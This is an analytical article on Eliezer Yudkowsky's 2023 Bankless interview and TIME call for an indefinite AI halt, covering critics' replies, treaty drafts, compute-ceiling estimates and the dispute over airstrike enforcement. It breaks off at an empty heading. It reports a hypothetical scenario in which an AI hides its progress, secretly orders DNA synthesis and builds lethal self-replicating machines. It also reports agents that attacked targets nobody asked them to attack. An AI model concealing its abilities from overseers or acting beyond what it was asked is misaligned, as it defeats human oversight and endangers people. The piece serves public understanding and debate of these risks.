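# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 public campaign to halt advanced AI

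## The Bankless interview of February 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for about two decades that a machine more capable than humanity would kill everyone unless its builders first solved a hard technical problem. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI. He also started LessWrong, a group blog where much of the debate about his views takes place. For most of those years he addressed specialists and enthusiasts, but in February and March 2023 he turned to a mass audience, beginning with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless.

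Readers need a few terms to follow the interview. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Current systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers called parameters. During a training run, a method called gradient descent repeatedly compares the network's output with a target and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. The most capable networks train on GPU clusters, which are large groups of linked specialised chips. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and researchers understand little of what the parameters encode, which is why Yudkowsky speaks of "giant inscrutable matrices". Alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue what its designers intend.

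OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the hosts of Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, said it had over 100 million users. They invited Yudkowsky to talk first about AI and then about how it intersects with crypto. Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) came out on 20 February and runs for an hour and 38 minutes. The hosts dropped the crypto half of the agenda because they could no longer see the point of it. A listener Q&A followed soon after. Yudkowsky explained that he had time for podcasts because he was on something of a sabbatical. After 20 years of work, he felt burned out and had concluded that humanity was going to die. Most of MIRI's lines of research had not panned out, and he was unsure what the institute would do with another $50 million.

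### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky was worried about superintelligence, by which he means a system that beats any human, and human civilization as a whole, at all cognitive tasks. ChatGPT itself did not worry him. He said it was not smart enough to do anything "really wrong", or really right either.

Yudkowsky used market prices to explain superintelligence to an audience of investors. An ordinary person cannot improve on the market's estimate of next week's Microsoft stock price, because the current price already reflects everything that person knows. The estimate may turn out wrong, but the person could not have predicted in which direction. Yudkowsky calls this efficiency relative to an observer. The chess engine Stockfish is efficient in its choice of moves: its move may fall short of perfect play, but a human who substitutes another will do worse. A superintelligence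 would be efficient relative to all of humanity on every subject, so anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken.

Someone who could predict every move the chess engine Stockfish makes would play at least as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win because they know its goal. Yudkowsky derives his forecast of extinction in the same way. He argues that whatever a superintelligence wants, some arrangement of matter will serve that purpose better than one in which people and their farms still exist, so expecting everyone to survive is like expecting Stockfish to blunder. In his view, the superintelligence would not need to hate people to kill them, because they are "made of atoms that it can use for something else".

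The comparison with Stockfish works well for capability but less well for goals, because Stockfish's programmers specified what counts as a win, while what a trained network would aim at is in dispute. The argument needs a separate reason to think that the network's aims would leave people out. Listeners asked why such an AI would not fly off and leave the Earth alone, or ignore humans as humans mostly ignore ants. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have to care about people only a very little to spare them. But he said that instilling a little care is as hard as instilling a lot, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11.

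### Natural selection as evidence about goals

Yudkowsky's main evidence that builders cannot choose an AI's goals comes from biology. For millions of generations, natural selection optimised human ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, the spread of a creature's genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Yet humans had no concept of a gene until scientists worked one out. Human drives led to reproduction fairly reliably in the ancestral environment, but people now use condoms, and men do not compete to donate to sperm banks. People also prefer ice cream, which resembles nothing in the ancestral environment, to the foods that shaped their taste. Yudkowsky concluded that no law of physics or mathematics guarantees that optimising hard for a simple criterion produces an intelligence that wants that criterion. He expected gradient descent to do no better than evolution and perhaps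 worse.

The most detailed reply came from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 5%. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he argued that the analogy between evolution and AI training matches up the wrong parts. He compared the genome to an AI's training code, since each sets up a learning process, and the brain's connections, which store what a person learns, to the network's parameters. Gradient descent changes the parameters directly, whereas evolution acts on the genome and has little effect on what any individual learns. Pope also argued that selection could not have made ancestral humans desire genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, while an AI trained on human writing will presumably have some concept of human values.

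On Pope's account, a new set of humans grew up with supermarkets, ate ice cream, found it rewarding and learned to seek it out. This makes the example less alarming, because it does not show one mind trained on the savannah behaving oddly in a supermarket. The lesson for AI would be to avoid rewarding bad actions. Pope admits this is hard, because the reward functions in modern training are often themselves learned and their makers do not know their exact shape.

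This argument succeeds against the evolution analogy as a forecast, because if evolution never had direct access to human values, its failure to install a particular one is weak evidence about a method that does. Yudkowsky's narrower claim survives, and Pope comes close to endorsing it. He thinks that training a network on an objective almost never produces a network that wants to maximise that objective. In his view, a language model predicts text without wanting to. Yudkowsky expects training to produce strange goals that nobody chose, while Pope expects tendencies that follow the training data and the rewarded behaviour, and so can be steered. Removing the evolutionary evidence does not establish that the steering will work in systems far more capable than those of 2023.

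Critics have continued to complain that Yudkowsky argues by analogy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same complaint about the book he later wrote with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They have a commercial stake in the matter, since their company works on AI.

Yudkowsky said that nobody knows how to align an AI even to a task that raises no hard ethical questions, so he did not think the difficulty lay in the subtleties of human morality. His example was making a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cellular level, without destroying the world as a side effect. An AI would have to be powerful to do this, because it requires technology that humans do not have.

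Pope objected that no upbringing could give a person duplicating a strawberry as their only goal, so the test demands something unlike the only process known to produce human values. Training instils tendencies that have plenty of examples, and there are many examples of people being helpful and following instructions but roughly none of people duplicating strawberries. He would train an AI on these broad aims and then direct it, under human supervision, through many steps of research towards the strawberry. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of alignment methods, but his proposal still relies on human supervisors being able to tell, at each step, whether a system inventing technology beyond their own is doing what they asked.

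### A single attempt

In the catastrophe Yudkowsky described, an AI in a research lab crosses a threshold of ability, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. It hides its progress. It emails instructions to a laboratory that synthesises DNA and proteins, pays an unwitting person to mix the results, and then builds microscopic machines that reproduce using sunlight and air. A few days later, everyone dies in the same second. He presented this as the plan of an AI only as clever as he is, though a cleverer one might find a better plan.

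Yudkowsky thought the danger was unlike other engineering problems because nobody gets to learn from the failure. In 1955 the founders of AI research thought that ten people could make substantial progress on language and self-improving machines in two months, but that progress took about 70 years. Scientific fields normally begin with such optimism and lose it by trying things that do not work. He thought people could align AGI in 50 years if they had unlimited retries. He asked listeners to imagine nuclear weapons made of laundry detergent. The pile spits out gold as it grows, until it reaches a size that nobody can calculate and ignites the atmosphere.

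Two months later, Bankless put the opposing case in *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had been debating Yudkowsky for over a decade. Hanson broke the catastrophe scenario into its assumptions. An AI of ordinary ability is assigned to improve itself. It finds a method far better than any its rivals have, which works across almost all tasks and keeps working through perhaps ten orders of magnitude of improvement. Its owners, who test and watch it, notice nothing until it can hide or defend itself. Along the way, it turns from a tool into an agent, and its goals change to something arbitrary. He thought each step unlikely and the combination far more so; elsewhere he has put the probability at much less than one percent.

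A Bankless host said that Hanson had not had a chance to hear the earlier episode, and parts of his rebuttal do not address what Yudkowsky said in it. Yudkowsky's argument did not require a mediocre system to discover a secret of self-improvement, since he also allowed for a lab that spends ten times as much on chips or finds a better algorithm. Nor did it require the AI's goals to change, because on his account they were never the intended ones. Hanson's question about the owners is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky answered that a smart AI does not announce itself, but this applies only once the AI is smart enough to conceal what it is doing, and Hanson was asking about the period before that.

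Hanson's other main point was that there would be many AIs. He observed that working people could overpower the retired and take their savings, but refrain because doing so would wreck the institutions that protect everybody else. AIs that needed law to keep the peace among themselves would have a similar reason to respect human property. Adams had asked Yudkowsky whether good AIs might restrain bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to make a good one, and that the first very powerful AI would kill everyone before anybody learned. He was assuming that one system would get far ahead of the rest, which Hanson denies.

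Hanson did not present his own forecast as reassuring. He expects human descendants, including artificial ones, to hold values that people today would find alien, and he thinks a violent seizure of human property is possible, though rare. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast of a transition within the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months. His rebuttal counts against a sudden takeover by a single machine, but it leaves open whether humans keep control in the end. He would rather accept the risk that they don't than stop AI development. He thought a pause on AI would last for decades, as the retreat from nuclear power after 1970 has.

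Yudkowsky had cited the board game Go as evidence that AI can improve quickly. Go programs went from professional standard to beating the world champion in about a year, and a later system taught itself from scratch in three days. Pope answered that Go has an exact score and allows unlimited practice games, while scientific research has neither. He added that competence averaged over many tasks has risen much more smoothly than competence at any single one.

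Pope also rejected the comparison with computer security, which Yudkowsky relies on heavily. In security, attackers adapt to a defence that stops 99% of attacks, so it soon stops almost none. Pope argued that gradient descent does not adapt to defeat its users, so a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would come close to a solution. His point holds for ordinary training, but he granted that a sufficiently bad failure would itself create an intelligent adversary, and Yudkowsky says there is no second try after such a failure.

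### What he thought could be done

Hoffman asked what Yudkowsky would do with total power over AI research for the 2020s. Yudkowsky said he would shut down all the large GPU clusters and put the best scientists on an island to look for a kind of AI that did not depend on gradient descent and inscrutable matrices. He added that even then, a decade was "really not a lot of time". He said that as dictator of OpenAI, he would rename it ClosedAI, try to end its deal with Microsoft, stop the publicity and work on systems that are easier to align. He expected this to fail too, but with more dignity.

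Yudkowsky saw no route from the world of 2023 to a ban that every country obeyed, and wondered how the United States and China would ever come to sign a treaty enforced with nuclear weapons. Because the threshold of danger could not be calculated, he did not know how anyone would convince politicians of it. He suspected that any hope lay in a technical solution, because technical problems can at least be solved in principle. He said that anyone hoping for a political solution had "frankly not understood the technical problem". He recommended little to Bankless listeners beyond not making things worse. The next month he published a call for a worldwide halt, which is a political remedy. The call's central measure had been the first item on his list for the island decade.

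### The forecasts in late 2026

Yudkowsky hoped that language models would stall with ChatGPT's generation or the next, and that a ten-year "AI winter" would follow, because the models work 80% of the time where many uses need 99.999%. He immediately added that he was not predicting this, and that some of the money pouring into the field would probably achieve something. He also doubted that this line of technology would be the one to end the world, though he allowed that it might by "like GPT-7". Language models have not stalled since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluation group METR (November 2026), reports that public models now complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. METR counts a task length as reached when a model succeeds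 half the time, so its measure cannot show that models have closed the reliability gap on which Yudkowsky based his hope. Pope's confidence that the existing methods had much further to go has held up better.

When asked how long humanity had, Yudkowsky first replied "How the hell would I know?" He then said it could be three years or 15, or 16 with an AI winter. He did not expect humanity to have 50 years without some giant catastrophe to civilization. The three-year date passed in February 2026, and the 15-year date is February 2038. The passing of the earliest date counts only slightly against him, because he gave no probabilities and most of the range is still ahead.

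Yudkowsky's most exact statement was that superintelligence will kill everyone before weaker AI systems have killed one million people. Only a million deaths from weaker AI could settle this while anyone is still alive, and nothing near that toll has occurred. The claim is therefore unrefuted, but it is also unsupported because no system yet beats humanity at every cognitive task. Yudkowsky gave no rule for counting deaths in which AI was one of several causes, such as people killed in a military strike on a target that software helped select, and whether the claim is refuted could depend on how those deaths are counted.

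## The TIME article and the halt it proposed

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, earlier that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every major developer, and to be imposed by governments if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories at the time, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve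 Wozniak.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In an article that TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that it understated the danger and asked for too little, although he respected the people who signed and thought six months was better than nothing. He was worried about what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans, whereas the letter was about "human-competitive" AI. The letter's position is closer to his than it looks, because "at least" six months sets no maximum, and in his view nobody could meet a standard of safety beyond reasonable doubt for decades. But he did not share the letter's assumption that experts could write adequate protocols during a pause.

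### Why he made a political appeal

Yudkowsky had dismissed hopes of a political solution on Bankless five weeks before the article appeared. Friends then told him that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him the day after the article appeared and asked what he had hoped to achieve. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, but that perhaps he was wrong. He said it seemed foolish and undignified not even to try to say what ought to happen.

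His evidence was second-hand, and he called it rumours. He told Patel that nobody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem, and two days after the article came out he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy. So although he had changed his mind about whether the public would listen, his forecast had hardly changed since February.

Patel asked why he did not wait for GPT-6, since calling for a halt before AI was dangerous might look like crying wolf. Yudkowsky agreed that current systems were not dangerous and thought GPT-5 probably would not end the world. But he thought that by then weaker models might be built into everything, making a halt harder politically and technically. He also expected training algorithms to keep improving, so a limit imposed at the level of GPT-5 would leave less time before systems became dangerous. OpenAI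 has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6 without a catastrophe, which lends some support to Patel's worry but does not affect the point about algorithms.

### The argument

Yudkowsky's case in the article rests on five premises:

1. If anyone builds AI much smarter than humans with anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone dies.
2. Nobody can calculate in advance when AI will become dangerous, and a lab could cross the line without noticing.
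3. Nobody has a workable plan for building such an AI and surviving.
4. AI took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long.
5. Failure kills the people who would have learned from it, so the first real attempt has to succeed.

He concluded that a six-month pause, though better than none, would be far too short and that large training runs had to stop indefinitely.

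It is easier to argue that six months is too short than to argue for an indefinite halt. Someone who thinks safety needs three years of work would also find six months too short, but would have no reason to stop for 30. Yudkowsky arrived at 30 years by halving the time AI capabilities had taken to develop, and did not base the figure on anything about alignment.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own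 development and a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

If Amodei is right, a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have left alignment researchers with little worth studying. But Yudkowsky told Patel that nobody would solve alignment in a few years and that a sane planet would use the halt to make people smarter.

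### Whether anyone has a plan

In the article, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI intended to make some future AI "do our AI alignment homework" and that DeepMind had no plan at all. He did not mention Anthropic. All three companies have since published safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer with such a framework names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to make biological weapons. The developer also states when it will test for them and how the results will affect its decisions about building or releasing a model. The frameworks are plans for noticing danger and holding back, and they do not explain how to make a superintelligence pursue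 what its builders intend, which is the plan Yudkowsky found missing.

The companies' nearest answer to that is still to have AI do the alignment research. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team for this purpose in July 2023 and later disbanded it, and automated research is a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in which four MIRI researchers defend their own draft treaty, accepts that the idea might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today. But it warns that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The AIs doing the research must also either be aligned already or do useful work despite being misaligned, and the paper says it is hard to be confident of either.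 It adds that no company has published a detailed plan for automating the work. The four researchers work for the institute Yudkowsky founded, so their scepticism is not independent of his, but a company could answer the last objection by publishing such a plan.

Amodei's own plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic has committed to the first step, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November the company postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. These measures provide time and let outsiders check what is happening. Anthropic's chief science officer gives "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without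 human oversight (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The companies now have plans, so Yudkowsky's statement is out of date if taken literally, but nobody has yet shown how to align a superintelligence.

### The clauses and their later versions

Yudkowsky set out the whole proposal in two paragraphs, and others have since tried to turn it into law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft published in November 2023, borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. According to its introduction, members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals. The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles and begins with a coalition led by the United States and China.

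Yudkowsky wanted the halt to be indefinite and worldwide. Scher and colleagues also set no end date and think it could last for decades, but they suggest conditions for lifting it. These include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, and agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence. Unlike Yudkowsky's article, their proposal also has exit terms. A country may leave on 12 months' notice, during which the others can make sure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

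Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the United States stopped first, he wrote, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. The MIRI draft also binds both states and companies. It requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve every training run above 10^22 operations.

He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, with no text from the internet, and never to the point where it could talk or plan. He would have dropped even this if it complicated matters. The draft allows more exceptions, since its technical body can license medical systems, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, in some cases above the general limit. This preserves more of the benefits of AI, but someone has to judge whether each system is as narrow as its developer says.

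Yudkowsky would have shut down all the large GPU clusters. Since the same chips can both train new models and run existing ones, this could have ended many AI services already in use. Scher and colleagues would instead require each country to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of their agreement taking effect. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that still has its chips could break the agreement and advance its AI quickly. If the world had destroyed its chips and chip factories, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

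Yudkowsky also wanted to track all GPUs sold. The supply chain makes this easier, because TSMC makes most AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces. The draft would subject that chain to inspection and require countries to find the chips they already have, since a secret project could use old chips too. It is looser than Yudkowsky's proposal on groups of chips below the limit of 16 H100s, which could stay where they are, with only "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sale.

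He called for immediate multinational agreements to keep banned work from moving abroad, and for force against a country outside them that was building a GPU cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. Their draft agreement denies non-members access to AI chips and begins with export controls and sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, says cyber or military action is for emergencies or cases where the alternatives have failed. A country that uses force must explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stops.

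The thresholds in the May summary are the same as in 2025. In the abstract of the version published in conference proceedings in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### The falling ceiling

Yudkowsky wanted a compute ceiling, a legal limit on the number of operations anyone may use to train one AI system, and he wanted it lowered over time to compensate for better algorithms. He gave no figures, but if better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a ceiling that starts at C must fall to C/g^t after t years to hold capability constant.

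Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. According to the research group Epoch AI, the method combines the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from better software. At that rate, the gain over three years is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, so the ceiling would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 to keep the best legal model from improving. If it stayed at 10^25, the best legal model would be as good as one that needed 2.2 × 10^27 operations at the start.

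The result depends heavily on the yearly rate, for which Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, using up to 10^19 operations, with combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 1.9-fold a year. The last column of the table gives the time 16 H100s would need for a run at the new ceiling, assuming, as the draft does, that they work at half their peak speed.

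| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Ceiling after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Patel and Han, small models | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3 years |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^22 | 34 days |

The ceiling might not have to fall sixfold every year, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and a low ceiling would remove part of that advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17, and the researchers extrapolated to 91 times at the scale of its first use in 2017.

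Other evidence suggests a faster fall. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Kaplan adds that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. If those overestimates have grown over time, outside researchers have attributed some algorithmic progress to compute.

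Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. A ceiling of 10^26 would therefore stop very little. California and New York both use 10^26 to decide which models fall under their AI safety laws, and Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. The far stricter MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23, and it lets its technical body lower these limits.

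Kaplan considers total training compute a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But he also opposes using loss alone as a limit, because reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards, can make a model much more capable while barely changing its loss. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on a capability index where o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The MIRI draft at least counts the operations in both stages. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

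Enforcing such a ceiling depends on how small a cluster inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that anything below 100 may be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 leaves a wide margin at first, since 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. But as algorithms improve, the cluster size that inspectors must watch for shrinks as fast as the ceiling. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the limit falls after three years from 16 H100s to 0.07 of one, which is less computing power than most consumer PCs have. Even at threefold a year, it falls to about 0.6 of an H100.

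For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, which Yudkowsky's article did not propose. They dislike the idea, but think that without it governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A compute ceiling would itself slow some of this research, since Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Patel and Han's result suggests that most of the gain at small scale comes from better data, which makes the restriction harder to police. The draft would also control data curation and data generation, but collecting and cleaning text is ordinary work in many fields, and an inspector would find it much harder to recognise than a data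 centre.

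## Airstrikes, nuclear risk and the public reaction

Two sentences about enforcement in Yudkowsky's TIME article drew most of the attention. In the first, he wrote that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

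Some critics read this as a proposal to use nuclear weapons against countries that refused to sign, and others as encouragement to private violence. The text supports neither reading. Governments carry out the strike, the target is a building, and the nuclear risk comes from how the other country might respond. But the second sentence is easy to misread because Yudkowsky does not specify who would fire first. One critic in the AI safety community at first took it as a nuclear threat. On rereading, the critic decided it probably meant conventional bombing, but still called it brinkmanship because bombing Russia or China would be an act of war.

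### The two clarifications

Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence on Twitter on 30 March, the day after the article came out. He argued that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and the police will shoot them if they try to escape, and that an effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein that a writer who favours such measures should admit the harm they could do, and he complained that critics were punishing him for doing so. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks local rules against new housing are wrong, but he would not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. He conceded that lawful force is sometimes bad and unlawful force sometimes defensible.

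The next day he clarified his position on nuclear weapons. He had meant that a coalition should use conventional weapons to destroy a dangerous data centre, even one in a nuclear-armed country that threatened to retaliate. He still thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons first made sense.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to say all this in advance. He thought both world wars began because countries were unclear about what would make them fight. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a Russian GPU cluster might kill everyone, they would destroy it whatever Russia threatened, so Russia would need to know they weren't bluffing. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would hold even if they were wrong about the cluster. His reasoning is good advice for an alliance that already believes such a cluster might kill everyone, but it gives no reason to believe that.

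Clear warnings may not be enough either. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the polite language of British warnings for weakness. A reader replied that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing and had the London embassy send translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If so, Hitler did not believe the warnings, and plainer wording would not have changed that. A threat to risk nuclear war over a data centre would be even harder to believe, unless the other side could see that the coalition really feared extinction.

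### The remark on Bankless

In his second note, Yudkowsky told readers to lower their trust in anyone who said he had proposed using nuclear weapons first. He had forgotten that on Bankless in February he had asked how the world could ever reach the point where the United States and China signed a treaty to "both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a GPU cluster.

He retracted the remark on 1 April in a post that a reader quotes under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that he had been speaking off the cuff and trying to picture a world that had survived, not recommending a way to get there. He added, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example".

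Critics had some basis for linking Yudkowsky to nuclear enforcement, because on the podcast he had imagined a treaty enforced that way as part of a good outcome. But he thought that outcome was out of reach, and the proposal he wrote five weeks later specified an airstrike. In 2026 he called the claim that he had proposed "nuking datacenters" a fabricated quotation. He is right that he did not use those words and that the article did not propose a nuclear strike, but anyone who had heard the podcast could have gotten the idea in good faith.

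### Striking a country that never signed

A more substantial objection is that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky conceded this and agreed that threatening to strike a non-signatory would be an extraordinary step for an alliance. He thought the threat was necessary because a plan that required every country to volunteer could not work. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He thought that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

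Critics answered that Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Another reader mentioned Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria, which also did not lead to war, but Syria had no nuclear weapons either. These cases show that a country can sometimes destroy a facility abroad without starting a war, but they are little evidence of what would happen if the target could destroy the attacker's cities, which is the case the second sentence in TIME was about.

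In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, which he says probably has about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building a secret data centre. The United States and China tell it to shut the site down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because it would fare badly and probably knows that. This scenario is more plausible than his Russian example, since the two strongest powers would be acting together against a much weaker one, but it doesn't address what happens if one of those two stays outside the agreement. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky's supporters would accept the bombing of an American data centre if China and Russia joined and the United States did not, and Yudkowsky's premises imply that they would have to.

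The non-signatory problem also weakens his first clarification. In 2023 he defended the airstrike as lawful force, but a country that never accepted the ban has broken no rule that binds it. His 2026 essay better explains how lawful force differs from other violence. Yudkowsky now argues that people fear violence because they cannot predict or avoid it, whereas a well-run state punishes only those who break rules they could have learned. A strike that follows a public warning meets that standard even if the target never signed the treaty, provided that the countries carrying it out keep to their own rules. A Russian reader commented that his government writes laws that everybody is bound to break, so that it can punish whomever it likes.

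People were still arguing over the clause in 2026, when Shapira, a podcaster who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, debated it with a critic, John Alioto. They discussed the lack of any exemption for non-signatories and what would follow if the United Nations voted for the treaty. Shapira argued that the proposal has the same structure as any other proposal for international law.

### How much nuclear risk is worth running

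Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical death by AI more than the likelihood that his remedy would cause nuclear war. The headline leaves out the conventional airstrike, but it is close to the priority he had asked diplomats to declare. Whether that priority is reasonable depends largely on how likely AI is to cause extinction.

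Suppose that a halt lowers the probability of extinction from p to r, and that enforcing it adds a probability q of a nuclear war that is h times as bad as extinction. The halt is then worth the nuclear risk if

p − r > q × h.

The following numbers are illustrative and are not anyone's estimates. If a halt adds a 10% risk of nuclear war, and the war would be half as bad as extinction, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the halt cuts the risk of extinction from 99% to 50%, the benefit is 0.49, nearly ten times the harm. If it cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, the benefit is 0.05, equal to the harm. Someone with the first set of beliefs should therefore accept an added risk of war of up to 98%, and someone with the second should accept no more than 10%.

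The result also depends on h. People who care most about future generations may think a nuclear war is far less bad than extinction, because the survivors could rebuild. If h is 0.1, the expected harm drops to 0.01 and the halt looks worthwhile even to the person who started at 10%. This may be why AI safety supporters disagreed so widely about the threshold. One thought the plan made sense for someone more than 99% sure of doom and was "absolutely insane" for anyone below 20%. Another thought a probability of 10% to 20% could justify a response on that scale.

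The reduction in risk is also uncertain. If inspectors would miss secret projects, or if a halt would only postpone the same disaster, then p − r is small even for someone certain that uncontrolled AI would be fatal. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the halt working as well as on his confidence in doom.

Another critic argued that anyone whose estimate of the danger is far above that of most experts should be wary of extreme action based on it, even after allowing for the disagreement. The critic acknowledged that this applies less to Yudkowsky than it might seem, because he was advising governments, which would also hear from experts who thought the danger smaller.

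### The reaction in 2023

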